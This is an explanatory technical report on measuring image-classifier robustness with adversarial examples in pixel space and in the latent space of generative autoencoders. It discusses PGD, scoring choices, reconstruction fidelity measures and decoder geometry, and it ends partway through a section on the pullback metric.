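# Testing the robustness of image classifiers in the latent space of generative autoencoders

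## Adversarial examples, pixel norms and autoencoders

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, or bedrooms and churches. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of images held out from training that it classifies correctly. In a robustness test, which is harsher, the tester changes an image in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. Usually the change is a slight adjustment to the pixels. In latent-space testing, the tester instead uses a second network, a generative autoencoder, to turn the image into a short list of numbers, changes those numbers, and turns the result back into an image for the classifier. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis,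 2020) uses this idea to define a set of scores for comparing classifiers. Most of these scores adapt older ones defined on pixels.

### The pixel test

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x with true label y and looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give x + r a chosen wrong label. Every pixel had to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They measured the size of r by its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they called the changed images adversarial examples. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, the typical change per pixel was about 0.0065.

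Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offers an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score would raise it by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when ε is small. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave enough like them near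 a given image for the same method to work. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one such change, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

In the standard pixel test, the tester picks a norm and a radius ε. The perturbation set for a test image x is the ball of radius ε around x, which contains every image whose distance from x is at most ε. The L-infinity norm measures distance by the largest single pixel difference, so each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the rest. If the classifier mislabels any image in the ball, it fails on x.

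Nobody can check every image in the ball, so the tester searches it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label. Its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The search takes a step of size α in that direction, and the projection Π moves the image back into the ball if the step took it outside. The search repeats this, often from several random starting points.

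PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. A PGD search that finds no errors therefore doesn't prove that none exist, although any error it does find is real. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

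### Frequency and severity

Scoring a classifier as a whole requires combining the results for many images. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines two measures for this, both based on pointwise robustness, ρ, which is the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. Adversarial frequency is the share of images that have an adversarial example within distance ε (ρ ≤ ε). Adversarial severity is an average of ρ.

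Bastani and colleagues define severity as the average of ρ, the distance from an image to its nearest error, over only the images with ρ ≤ ε, because they hold that errors further away do not matter. Buzhinsky and colleagues average over all images, so that severity does not depend on ε. If three images have their nearest errors at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and ε is 0.3, two of the three fail and the frequency is 2/3. Severity is 0.15 by the first definition and 0.3 by the second. The other two rows of the table change one distance each.

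| Distances to the nearest error | Frequency at ε = 0.3 | Severity, errors within ε only | Severity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the classifier is more robust, but severity in the restricted sense has fallen because the improved image is no longer included in the average. The plain average rises, as it should, so from here on "adversarial severity" means the plain average, where larger is more robust. This measure also has a weakness, since one image that was already safe can raise the score without making any failing image safer, as in the third row.

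A network that is more accurate on clean images can have a lower severity. Buzhinsky and colleagues trained several networks to tell male from female faces in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A conventionally trained network classified 97.5% of clean images correctly and had a severity of 0.0041 in a scaled L2 norm. A network trained on noisy images classified 96.8% correctly, but its severity was more than three times as high, at 0.0143.

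Both scores also depend on the search. The search may not find the nearest adversarial example, so the distance it reports can be too large and make the classifier look more robust than it is. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one search algorithm. The new network looked more robust when they tested it with the same algorithm, but not when they used a more accurate one.

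### What the pixel ball leaves out

Even a perfect search would cover only the images in the ball, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that such adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally. This hardly matters to someone defending a system, since an attacker can make them on purpose, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how a classifier will handle ordinary photographs. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) object that pixel noise gives little insight into how a classifier will behave under natural variation. They cite an earlier finding that small changes in lighting could make self-driving systems go wrong, a kind of failure that pixel attacks do not uncover.

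The ball also leaves out many changes that people barely notice. If a white line one pixel wide on a black background shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels it leaves go from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out that closeness in pixel norm is sufficient but not necessary for images to look alike. They tried rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, checking 775 combinations for each image. With the worst combination for each image, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Training against pixel attacks did not fix this, and they found robustness to those attacks largely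 independent of robustness to rotations and shifts.

The problem persists in networks larger than those of 2017. The most accurate model tested in *Lost in Translation* (2024) was DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. Its answer stayed the same on fewer than 63% of images when an adversary could choose a one-pixel shift.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that images close in pixel norm look alike, but even this has exceptions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while barely changing the image in pixel norm, and that two images from different classes can lie very close together. The ε-ball therefore excludes some harmless changes and, if ε is large, may include harmful ones.

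Engstrom and colleagues searched over three numbers, an angle and two shifts, which a formula turned into a new image. These numbers form a small latent space, and the formula is its decoder, written by hand. Nobody can write such a formula for the age of a face or the shape of a handwritten loop, so researchers have to learn it from data.

This looks feasible because of the data manifold hypothesis, the assumption that realistic images fill only a thin curved region of pixel space, called the data manifold. Pixels chosen at random give static and practically never a face. A position on the manifold can be described with far fewer numbers than there are pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested where ordinary adversarial examples lie in relation to the manifold. They built a set of letters from 1,000 fonts using known shifts,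 rotations and other transformations, so they knew the manifold exactly. The nearest point on the manifold to each PGD adversarial example was nearly always the original image, which meant the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. On real handwriting they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images, and they found the same result.

A classifier can also fail on images that lie on the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that is still realistic and whose true label is still y. Stutz and colleagues define the second condition as y remaining the most likely label under the true data distribution. That distribution is unknown for real photographs, so a learned model has to approximate it.

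### Autoencoders, and what makes one generative

An autoencoder has an encoder E that turns an image into a short vector z, the latent code, and a decoder D that turns z back into an image. For the CelebA faces, Buzhinsky and colleagues used codes of 511 numbers for colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, roughly one number for every 96 pixel values. The simplest training rule is to make D(E(x)) resemble the original image x. This is enough for compression but of little use for testing, because it does not constrain where the codes lie in latent space, and a region between the codes of two real images may decode to nonsense.

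The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds such a constraint. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

The second term is the reconstruction term, usually the squared difference between the input and the decoded image. The first term pulls the codes towards the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of the code, and training samples the code as z = μ + σζ, where ζ is standard Gaussian noise. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions, is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per coordinate. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero divergence and carries no information about the image. One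 with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries precise information about the image but has a divergence of about 3.8, so training has to balance the two terms. Because of the noise, the decoder must map all the codes around μ to something like x, which smooths the latent space.

This pull towards the prior makes an autoencoder generative. The decoder should turn a random code drawn from the prior into a plausible new image, and the encoder should turn a real image into a code that looks like a draw from the prior. Buzhinsky and colleagues assume that a well-trained model does both. The encoder doesn't have to be random. Lu and Chen also build deterministic versions, in which the encoder outputs the code directly and training still matches the codes to the prior. They warn that the match is never perfect. The latent space can have holes where training data were sparse, and codes with low probability under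 the prior tend to decode badly.

VAEs tend to produce blurred images, while generative adversarial networks (GANs) usually produce sharper ones. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A VAE-GAN combines the two by using the VAE's decoder as the generator, so the decoder is trained to produce images that resemble the input and that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. Stutz and colleagues used a separate VAE-GAN for each class.

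A plain GAN has no encoder to find the code of a given photograph. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate inverter, I, to minimize two errors. The first is the distance between a real image x and its reconstruction G(I(x)), where G is the generator. The second is the distance between a randomly drawn code z and I(G(z)), the code recovered from the image that z generates. This second error can be measured because the correct code is known. Buzhinsky and colleagues worked without an inverter on MNIST, finding each code by gradient descent, which adjusts z until G(z) looks like x. Either method gives the tester a working E and D, and the rest of the procedure is the same as with an autoencoder.

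### The five steps

1. Encode the test image: z = E(x).
2. Change the code: z′ = z + ζ, where ζ is now the latent perturbation.
3. Decode it: x′ = D(z′).
4. Run the classifier on the result: f(x′).
5. Compare the answer with the true label y.

Stutz and colleagues set the pixel attack and the latent attack side by side, and in symbols they differ very little:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(f(x+\delta), y)\ \ \text{with}\ \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad \max_{\zeta}\ L(f(D(z+\zeta)), y)\ \ \text{with}\ \ \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

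The pixel limit ε and the latent limit η are both set to 0.3, but they are not comparable, because ε is a share of the brightness range and η is a distance between codes. PGD can search in either space, because the gradient passes back through the decoder, but the resulting images look quite different. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, both attacks make the classifier label a handwritten digit "2", but the pixel attack covers the digit in speckle, while the latent search slightly thickens the bottom stroke and thins the one above.

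Small choices in these steps affect what counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues compare f(x′) with f(x), the classifier's earlier answer, so their method needs no labels, but it counts a correction as an error if the first answer was wrong. Buzhinsky and colleagues compare f(x′) with the true label of x, which avoids this problem as long as that label is still correct for x′. Step 2 does not cause every wrong answer, because encoding and decoding alter an image somewhat even when the code stays the same.

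In this report, the classifier under test is a separate network, and the autoencoder is only a tool for testing it. Lu and Chen study a similar-sounding problem that involves no classifier. In their communication system, an encoder sends codes to a distant decoder over a channel that an attacker can disturb. They use PGD to find the change to the code, within a small distance of the original, that most damages the decoded image, and they measure the damage by image quality. On MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CelebA, reconstructions got steadily worse as the allowed distance grew. Lu and Chen count a ruined image as a successful attack, but such an image is no use for testing a classifier, because misclassifying an image that no longer shows anything is not evidence against the classifier.

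## What encoding and decoding alone does to a test image

Encoding and decoding alone alter an image, so when the classifier mislabels a decoded image, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the latent perturbation. To find out which, the tester first runs the classifier on the unperturbed reconstruction D(E(x)).

### Accuracy on reconstructed and generated images

Buzhinsky and colleagues define two baseline scores. Latent reconstruction accuracy (LRA) is the probability that the classifier gives the right label to the reconstruction of a real image. Latent generation accuracy (LGA) is the probability that it gives the right label to an image decoded from a random code. They use a separate encoder $E_y$ and decoder $D_y$ for each class y, so in this report's notation the two scores are

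$$\mathrm{LRA}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(D_y(E_y(x))) = y\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LGA}(f) = \Pr_{y,\ z\sim p(z)}\big[f(D_y(z)) = y\big]$$

For LRA, (x, y) is a random test image with its label. For LGA, y is a random class, with common classes more likely than rare ones, and z is a random code from the prior. The tester estimates either score as the fraction of images the classifier gets right. LRA requires an encoder and held-out images, while LGA requires only a decoder, which can produce as many images as the tester wants.

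### Which images belong in a robustness score

The tester has to compare the classifier's answers for each original image and its reconstruction. Comparing only LRA with ordinary accuracy can hide changes, because the autoencoder may make some images harder to classify and others easier.

| | Classifier right on D(E(x)) | Classifier wrong on D(E(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right on x | Errors appear only after a latent perturbation | Encoding and decoding cause the error |
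| Classifier wrong on x | Encoding and decoding hide a real error | The classifier fails with or without the autoencoder |

A latent robustness score should include only images that the classifier labels correctly in both the original and the reconstruction. If it mislabels the reconstruction, the smallest latent change that produces an error is zero, which lowers the average even though the tester's autoencoder may have caused the error. If it mislabels the original but not the reconstruction, the image is assigned a positive distance even though the classifier fails on the real photograph.

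The two overall accuracies don't determine how many images fall in each cell. Suppose a classifier gets 97.5% of the originals and 98.4% of the reconstructions right. It could get anywhere from 95.9% to 97.5% of the images right both times, and encoding and decoding could have caused new errors on anywhere from 0% to 1.6% of them.

Buzhinsky and colleagues average their latent scores over all test images, without this sorting. This makes little difference when LRA is 98%, but for one group of their networks LRA was 89.9%. About one image in ten would then count as a distance of zero, and leaving those images out would raise the average by roughly 11%.

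Sorting also removes the hardest images, so the score applies to an easier test set than the original. The tester should report how many images sorting removed. To compare two classifiers fairly, the tester should use the images that both classify correctly before and after encoding and decoding, because otherwise the weaker classifier is tested only on images that are easy for it.

### The classifiers and autoencoders in the main experiments

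For MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues trained ten Wasserstein GANs, one per digit, with codes of 64 numbers. For CelebA, they trained two PIONEER networks, one on female faces and one on male faces. PIONEER is a generative autoencoder that grows from low to high resolution during training. They trained two more on LSUN scene photographs, one on bedrooms and one on church exteriors. All four PIONEER networks use codes of 511 numbers.

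They tested five kinds of classifier, all small convolutional networks with between 17,000 and 497,000 trainable parameters:

- "Undertrained" networks saw 100,000 random training images, which counts as one epoch, and then stopped.
- "Non-robust" networks continued from there for up to seven more epochs.
- "Augmented" networks trained on images with small shifts and distortions, altered colours and erased patches.
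- "Robust" networks started from the non-robust ones and continued on images with strong, visible Gaussian noise. This was a cheaper substitute for training on PGD examples.
- "Both" networks combined augmentation with noise.

In the 2020 preprint, which tested one network of each kind, the non-robust CelebA network classified 97.5% of the original photographs correctly and 98.4% of the reconstructions, as Buzhinsky and colleagues report. On LSUN, the non-robust network went the other way, from 98.0% to 96.8%. The journal version uses three networks of each kind and gives averages, in per cent:

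| Networks | CelebA clean | CelebA LRA | CelebA LGA | LSUN clean | LSUN LRA | LSUN LGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 94.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| Non-robust | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Augmented | 96.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Robust | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 96.4 |
| Both | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

On MNIST, clean accuracy and LRA differ by at most 0.4 points. On LSUN, every group's accuracy is 0.8 to 2.9 points lower on reconstructions. The smaller drops could be due to chance, because the LSUN validation set has only 600 images, which gives an accuracy near 98% a standard error of about 0.6 points.

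The journal version also adds a fourth case study, on ImageNet, using BigGAN, a pretrained GAN that generates an image of a requested class from a code of 128 numbers. Buzhinsky and colleagues had no encoder for it, and searching for each photograph's code by gradient descent would have taken too long, so they did not compute LRA. LGA was higher than clean accuracy for all five pretrained classifiers. The gap was 4 points for ResNeXt (72.2% on real images, 76.1% on generated ones) and 23 points for the much older AlexNet (49.5% and 72.1%). ResNeXt was the most accurate on real images, but a smaller ResNet scored highest on generated ones, at 77.9%. To get better-looking images, the experimenters had shrunk the random codes by a quarter, which probably also made the images more typical of their class and so easier to classify.

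### When the true label chooses the decoder

The CelebA classifiers do better on reconstructions than on the original photographs, even though a reconstruction cannot contain anything new about the person pictured. The improvement is possible because encoding and decoding can add information about the label. A photograph labelled "male" goes through an autoencoder trained only on male faces. The decoder fills in whatever the code leaves open with features common among male faces, so an ambiguous face may come back looking more clearly male.

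In the extreme case, a decoder could ignore the latent code and always return the same easily recognizable face from its class. Any competent classifier would then have an LRA of 100%, even though the autoencoder would not have reconstructed the test images.

The autoencoder may also help by removing details that confuse the classifier. Defense-GAN, an earlier defence against adversarial examples, relies on this effect by replacing the classifier's input with a similar image from a GAN. Buzhinsky and colleagues note its resemblance to LRA. The CelebA results fit this explanation fairly well. The three groups that trained without noise gain 0.8 to 1.1 points on reconstructions, while the two groups that trained with noise gain nothing. Removing fine detail should help the noise-trained networks least, because they have already learned to classify images without it, whereas a decoder that was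 only revealing the label should help all five groups. This evidence is indirect, and both effects may be present.

A direct check would be to also pass every photograph through an autoencoder trained on a different class. If the classifier labels male faces as female after the female autoencoder reconstructs them, the decoder is supplying the class. Another check would be to train one autoencoder on both classes and see whether the gain in accuracy disappears. Buzhinsky and colleagues report neither check, so an LRA above clean accuracy should not be taken as a sign that the reconstructions have lost nothing.

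They do find that classifiers with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher LRA and LGA, and they conclude from this that their generative models are good enough for the rest of their tests. The correlation shows that better classifiers stay better on decoded images, but it would look much the same if the decoders were making the task easier for all of them. LGA is above clean accuracy in every row of the table, on both datasets, and the largest gap (3.6 points) is on LSUN, where the generated images have visible flaws.

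Giving each class its own decoder is still useful because it makes a latent perturbation less likely to turn the image into a member of another class.

### What a decoder loses, and what it invents

A PIONEER code has far fewer numbers than its image has pixel values, so many photographs that differ only in fine detail must share nearly the same code. The decoder has to produce one image for all of them, and that image depends on the training loss.

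Suppose the code doesn't determine whether a pixel was black (0) or white (1), and each is equally likely. If the decoder outputs grey (0.5), the squared error is 0.25 either way. If it outputs black or white, the error is 0 or 1 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. Training with squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards grey, which blurs textures such as fur or grass. Paul, Bansal and Goldstein (2026), in *ChannelTok*, saw noticeable blurring when they trained their autoencoder with squared error. They instead used absolute error with a perceptual loss, which compares the original and reconstructed images in the features of a pretrained network, and an adversarial loss.

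An adversarial loss comes from a discriminator like the one in a GAN. The discriminator soon learns to distinguish real fur from a grey smear, so the decoder has to produce a sharp pattern. That pattern looks realistic but may differ from the original. In the single-pixel example, a decoder that commits to one value will be wrong half the time. Invented texture hardly matters when the classifier only has to tell a bedroom from a church, but it could matter a great deal for two bird species with different wing markings, because the decoder could replace one species' markings with the other's.

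Some of the loss comes from the encoder. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) left several published decoders unchanged and chose different codes for the same images, which brought the reconstructions closer to the originals in pixel terms. A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the decoder can't produce a better one.

### How to measure fidelity, and what the measures miss

Papers on autoencoders usually report some combination of three measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared pixel error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

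$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

R is the brightness range. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is 10% of that range, and each further 6 dB halves it.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the original and the reconstruction using features from a pretrained network. Lower values mean the images are more alike. Lu and Chen prefer it to pixel error because it follows human perception more closely.

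Reconstruction FID (rFID) applies the Fréchet Inception distance to two whole sets of images, the originals and their reconstructions. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and each set is summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features:

$$\mathrm{rFID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better here too. The same formula without the "r" compares real images with newly generated ones.

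These measures often disagree. In *One-D-Piece*, Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared their autoencoder with WebP, an ordinary image format. WebP had a better PSNR (26.18 dB against 19.04) but a much worse rFID (31.98 against 1.08), and its files were about five times as large. They attribute their model's low PSNR to its perceptual and adversarial losses, which favor realistic images over exact pixels. The measures can disagree just as badly when comparing two learned autoencoders. In a comparison by Paul and colleagues at equal code length, FlexTok had the best rFID (2.97) and the worst LPIPS (0.228), while DOVE had the worst rFID (13.82) and the best LPIPS (0.153).

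None of the three measures shows whether the evidence for the class survives, which is what a tester mainly wants to know. PSNR weights every pixel equally, so a smudged beak lowers it very little if the sky behind the bird is accurate. A large pixel error can also be harmless. In the scaled L2 norm, the CelebA reconstructions of Buzhinsky and colleagues differ from the originals by 0.175 for female faces and 0.205 for male faces, while the average adversarial change that fools their non-robust networks is only 0.0028. Reconstruction changes a face more than sixty times as much as that, yet the networks' accuracy goes up.

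LPIPS comes closer to what matters for recognition, but it averages differences over the whole image and relies on the features of another network, which may not be the ones the tested classifier uses. rFID never compares an image with its own reconstruction. If a test set had as many cats as dogs, and the decoder returned a different dog from the set for every cat and a different cat for every dog, the two sets would be identical and rFID would be zero, yet a good classifier would be wrong about nearly every reconstruction. FID is also fragile because the network it is built on is fragile. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* shows that changes too small to see can worsen the scores of real photographs, and that images of low visual quality can get very good scores.

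### Current autoencoders

Image autoencoders have improved a great deal since PIONEER, mainly because image generators depend on them. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion generates a code, which a decoder turns into an image. Autoencoders built for this purpose are often called tokenizers, especially when the code is a sequence of entries from a fixed list.

Their codes are often much larger than PIONEER's, so less of the image is lost in encoding and the decoder has less to fill in. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares autoencoders that keep 16 numbers for every block of 8 by 8 pixels, or one number for every 12 pixel values, compared with one for every 96 in PIONEER.

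*Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (2025) reports reconstruction figures for SD-VAE and SDXL-VAE, the autoencoders of two generations of Stable Diffusion. *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) reports better figures for an autoencoder whose encoder comes from a vision-language model. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports a similar rFID from a highly compressed code. All the figures are for ImageNet.

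| Autoencoder | PSNR (dB) | rFID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 25.08 | 0.78 | *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* |
| SDXL-VAE | 26.04 | 0.68 | *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* |
| VGT-AE | 26.67 | 0.50 | *Visual Generation Tuning* |
| SemTok | | 0.67 | *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* |
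| One-D-Piece-L-256 | 19.04 | 1.08 | Miwa and colleagues |

If the PIONEER reconstruction errors refer to pixel values between −1 and 1, the scale on which the classifiers were trained, they correspond to a PSNR of roughly 19 to 21 dB. The typical pixel error would then be 9 to 12% of the brightness range, compared with about 5% for the best PSNR in the table. This comparison is rough because the images differ.

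A newer design, the representation autoencoder, freezes a vision network already trained to recognise things and trains only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. These features keep more fine detail than one might expect from such a network. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an rFID of 0.58 with DINOv2 as the encoder, falling to 0.49 with a larger decoder, and *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that combining the encoder's last several layers improves reconstruction further. The design is attractive for robustness testing because an encoder built for recognition should keep what matters for recognition. It is a problem, however, if the classifier under test is itself built on DINOv2, because details that DINOv2 discards never reach the decoder and the test could not vary them in a controlled way.

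Nearly all these evaluations measure only fidelity. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* compares autoencoders by PSNR and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) adds LPIPS and rFID. *VFM-VAE* (2025) reports the Inception Score of its reconstructions. This score uses a classifier, but it rises when the predictions are confident and varied, whether or not they match the labels.

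*TokBench* (2025) tests whether text remains legible and faces keep their identity, with an emphasis on small text and small faces. *VTBench* (2025) tests how well detail and text are preserved. Someone testing a classifier that reads road signs would learn more from these benchmarks than from rFID.

Good results on ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of image. *VAEVQ* (2025) includes brain scans in its comparison and suggests that an autoencoder relying on features learned from ordinary pictures may distort the meaning of medical images.

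### Classifiers on reconstructed images

Miwa and colleagues ran a classifier on reconstructed ImageNet images and used the output of ConvNeXt, a strong pretrained classifier, as the right answer instead of the human label. This is a useful measure of whether the answer stays the same, but it counts a mistake as correct if the classifier makes it both before and after reconstruction. So it cannot replace LRA or the sorting of images into the four cells.

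Telling similar classes apart is a harder test. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) reconstructed photographs of two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, from the inner layers of a ResNet-50 and trained new classifiers on reconstructions of this kind. Accuracy on the pair ranged from 81.7% to 91.7%, or 49 to 55 correct answers on 60 test photographs, so chance could explain much of the variation. Because these classifiers were trained on reconstructions, their accuracy shows how much evidence a network can learn to find in such images. A classifier trained only on real photographs might find less.

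Training a classifier on decoded images can greatly improve how well it handles them. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to identify which image generator had made a picture, after passing every training and test image through the same autoencoder. The classifier was right 100% of the time with both the Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image autoencoders, so even faint traces of an image's origin can evidently survive encoding and decoding. But a latent test uses an existing classifier as it is, and retraining it on decoded images would change the classifier being tested.

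The tester also can't skip the decoder and look for the class in the code. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the ImageNet class from the codes of several autoencoders. Accuracy was 4.9% for SD-VAE and at least 63.5% for the others. SD-VAE still reconstructs photographs well, so its code must contain most of the class evidence in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

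The same work uses a current equivalent of LGA. It generates 50,000 images and counts how many a ResNet-50 assigns to the requested class. A low count is hard to interpret because the generator may have produced a poor code, the decoder may have decoded a good one badly, or the ResNet-50 may be wrong.

### Small changes that upset the autoencoder

Encoders and decoders are neural networks too, and small changes to their input can cause large errors, much as they can in classifiers. Lu and Chen found that a small change to the code can ruin the decoded image. For encoders, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer found that barely visible changes to an image can make the autoencoders of current latent diffusion models reconstruct it much less accurately (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026).

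A high LRA on ordinary test images does not guarantee that the autoencoder will work well on unusual ones, such as images already altered to mislead a network. It also does not guarantee that the decoder will work well on neighbouring codes, so a search for codes that make the classifier fail may instead find codes that make the decoder fail. Testers should also measure fidelity on real photographs, because autoencoders tend to reconstruct images from their own generator more accurately than real ones.

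## How distance in latent space differs from a pixel norm

A latent test needs a limit on how far the code may move, just as a pixel test needs a radius ε. If the tester allows any latent perturbation v with norm at most r, the perturbation set contains every image that the decoder produces from the permitted codes. Here it is to the right of the pixel ball:

$$\{\,x+\delta : \|\delta\|\le \epsilon\,\} \qquad\qquad \{\,D(z+v) : \|v\|\le r\,\},\quad z=E(x)$$

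The latent radius r limits only the change to the code. How much the image changes depends on the decoder, the starting code and the direction of v.

The two sets also have different centres. When r = 0, the latent set contains only the reconstruction D(z). For the CelebA faces, reconstruction alone changes the image far more than a typical pixel attack does, so a fair comparison requires centring the pixel ball on D(z) as well.

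With the L2 norm the permitted codes form a ball, and with the L-infinity norm they form a box. Stutz and colleagues use a box in which each of ten coordinates may move by up to 0.3. For their learned decoders they also keep every coordinate between −2 and 2, a range that contains most of the probability under a standard Gaussian prior. The corners of the box are 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 from its centre. With 511 coordinates this distance would be 6.8, so the same limit allows much longer moves in a larger latent space. The box also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the codes and building the reverse rotation into the decoder would not affect any image, the Gaussian prior or the L2 ball, but the box would then contain different codes.

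### How much the image changes

For a short latent step,

$$D(z+v) \approx D(z) + Jv$$

where J, the decoder's Jacobian at z, lists how fast each pixel value changes with each coordinate of the code. For the PIONEER autoencoders, J has 49,152 rows (one for each colour value in a 128 by 128 image) and 511 columns. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches steps along a particular set of perpendicular latent directions.

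Suppose a code has two numbers and J has singular values 10 and 0.5. A latent step of 0.1 along the first direction changes the image by 1.0 in L2 norm, while the same step along the second changes it by 0.05. The latent ball of radius 0.1 therefore decodes to an ellipse twenty times as long as it is wide. Changing the image by 1.0 along the second direction would take a latent step of 2, which may well be too long for the approximation to hold.

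This stretching also affects PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the code is Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to the pixels, so its component along each singular direction is the pixel gradient's component along the corresponding image change, multiplied by the singular value. If the classifier were equally sensitive to both image changes in the example, the latent gradient would be twenty times as strong along the fast direction, and PGD would at first move almost entirely in that direction.

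Real decoders are far more uneven than this. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured the stretching in several well-known GANs, using LPIPS distance instead of pixel distance. The squared singular values ranged over 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the fastest direction changed the image at least 300 times as fast as the slowest. In BigGAN, the fast directions changed things like the object's size and which way its head faced, while the slower ones changed the background, the shading or fine pixel detail. When Wang and Ponce moved codes along the slowest directions, over half of the people they asked saw no change. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) describes the singular values of StyleGAN2, another image generator, as sparse, meaning that few are large.

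A tester who tries only random latent directions is unlikely to notice that some directions change the image much faster than others, because a random direction mixes fast and slow ones. Wang and Ponce call this an "illusion of isotropy". They show that the variance of the squared rate of change across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the squared singular values, where n is the length of the code. For n = 511, this makes the standard deviation 16 times smaller. Random noise of a given latent size therefore changes the image by roughly the same amount each time, while a gradient search with the same latent limit can find the few directions that change it much more.

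### The pullback metric and the Lipschitz constant

One way to relate the two measures is to define the length of a latent step as the length of the image change it causes:

$$\|v\|_{G}^2 = v^{\top} G v = \|Jv\|^2, \qquad G = J^{\top}J$$

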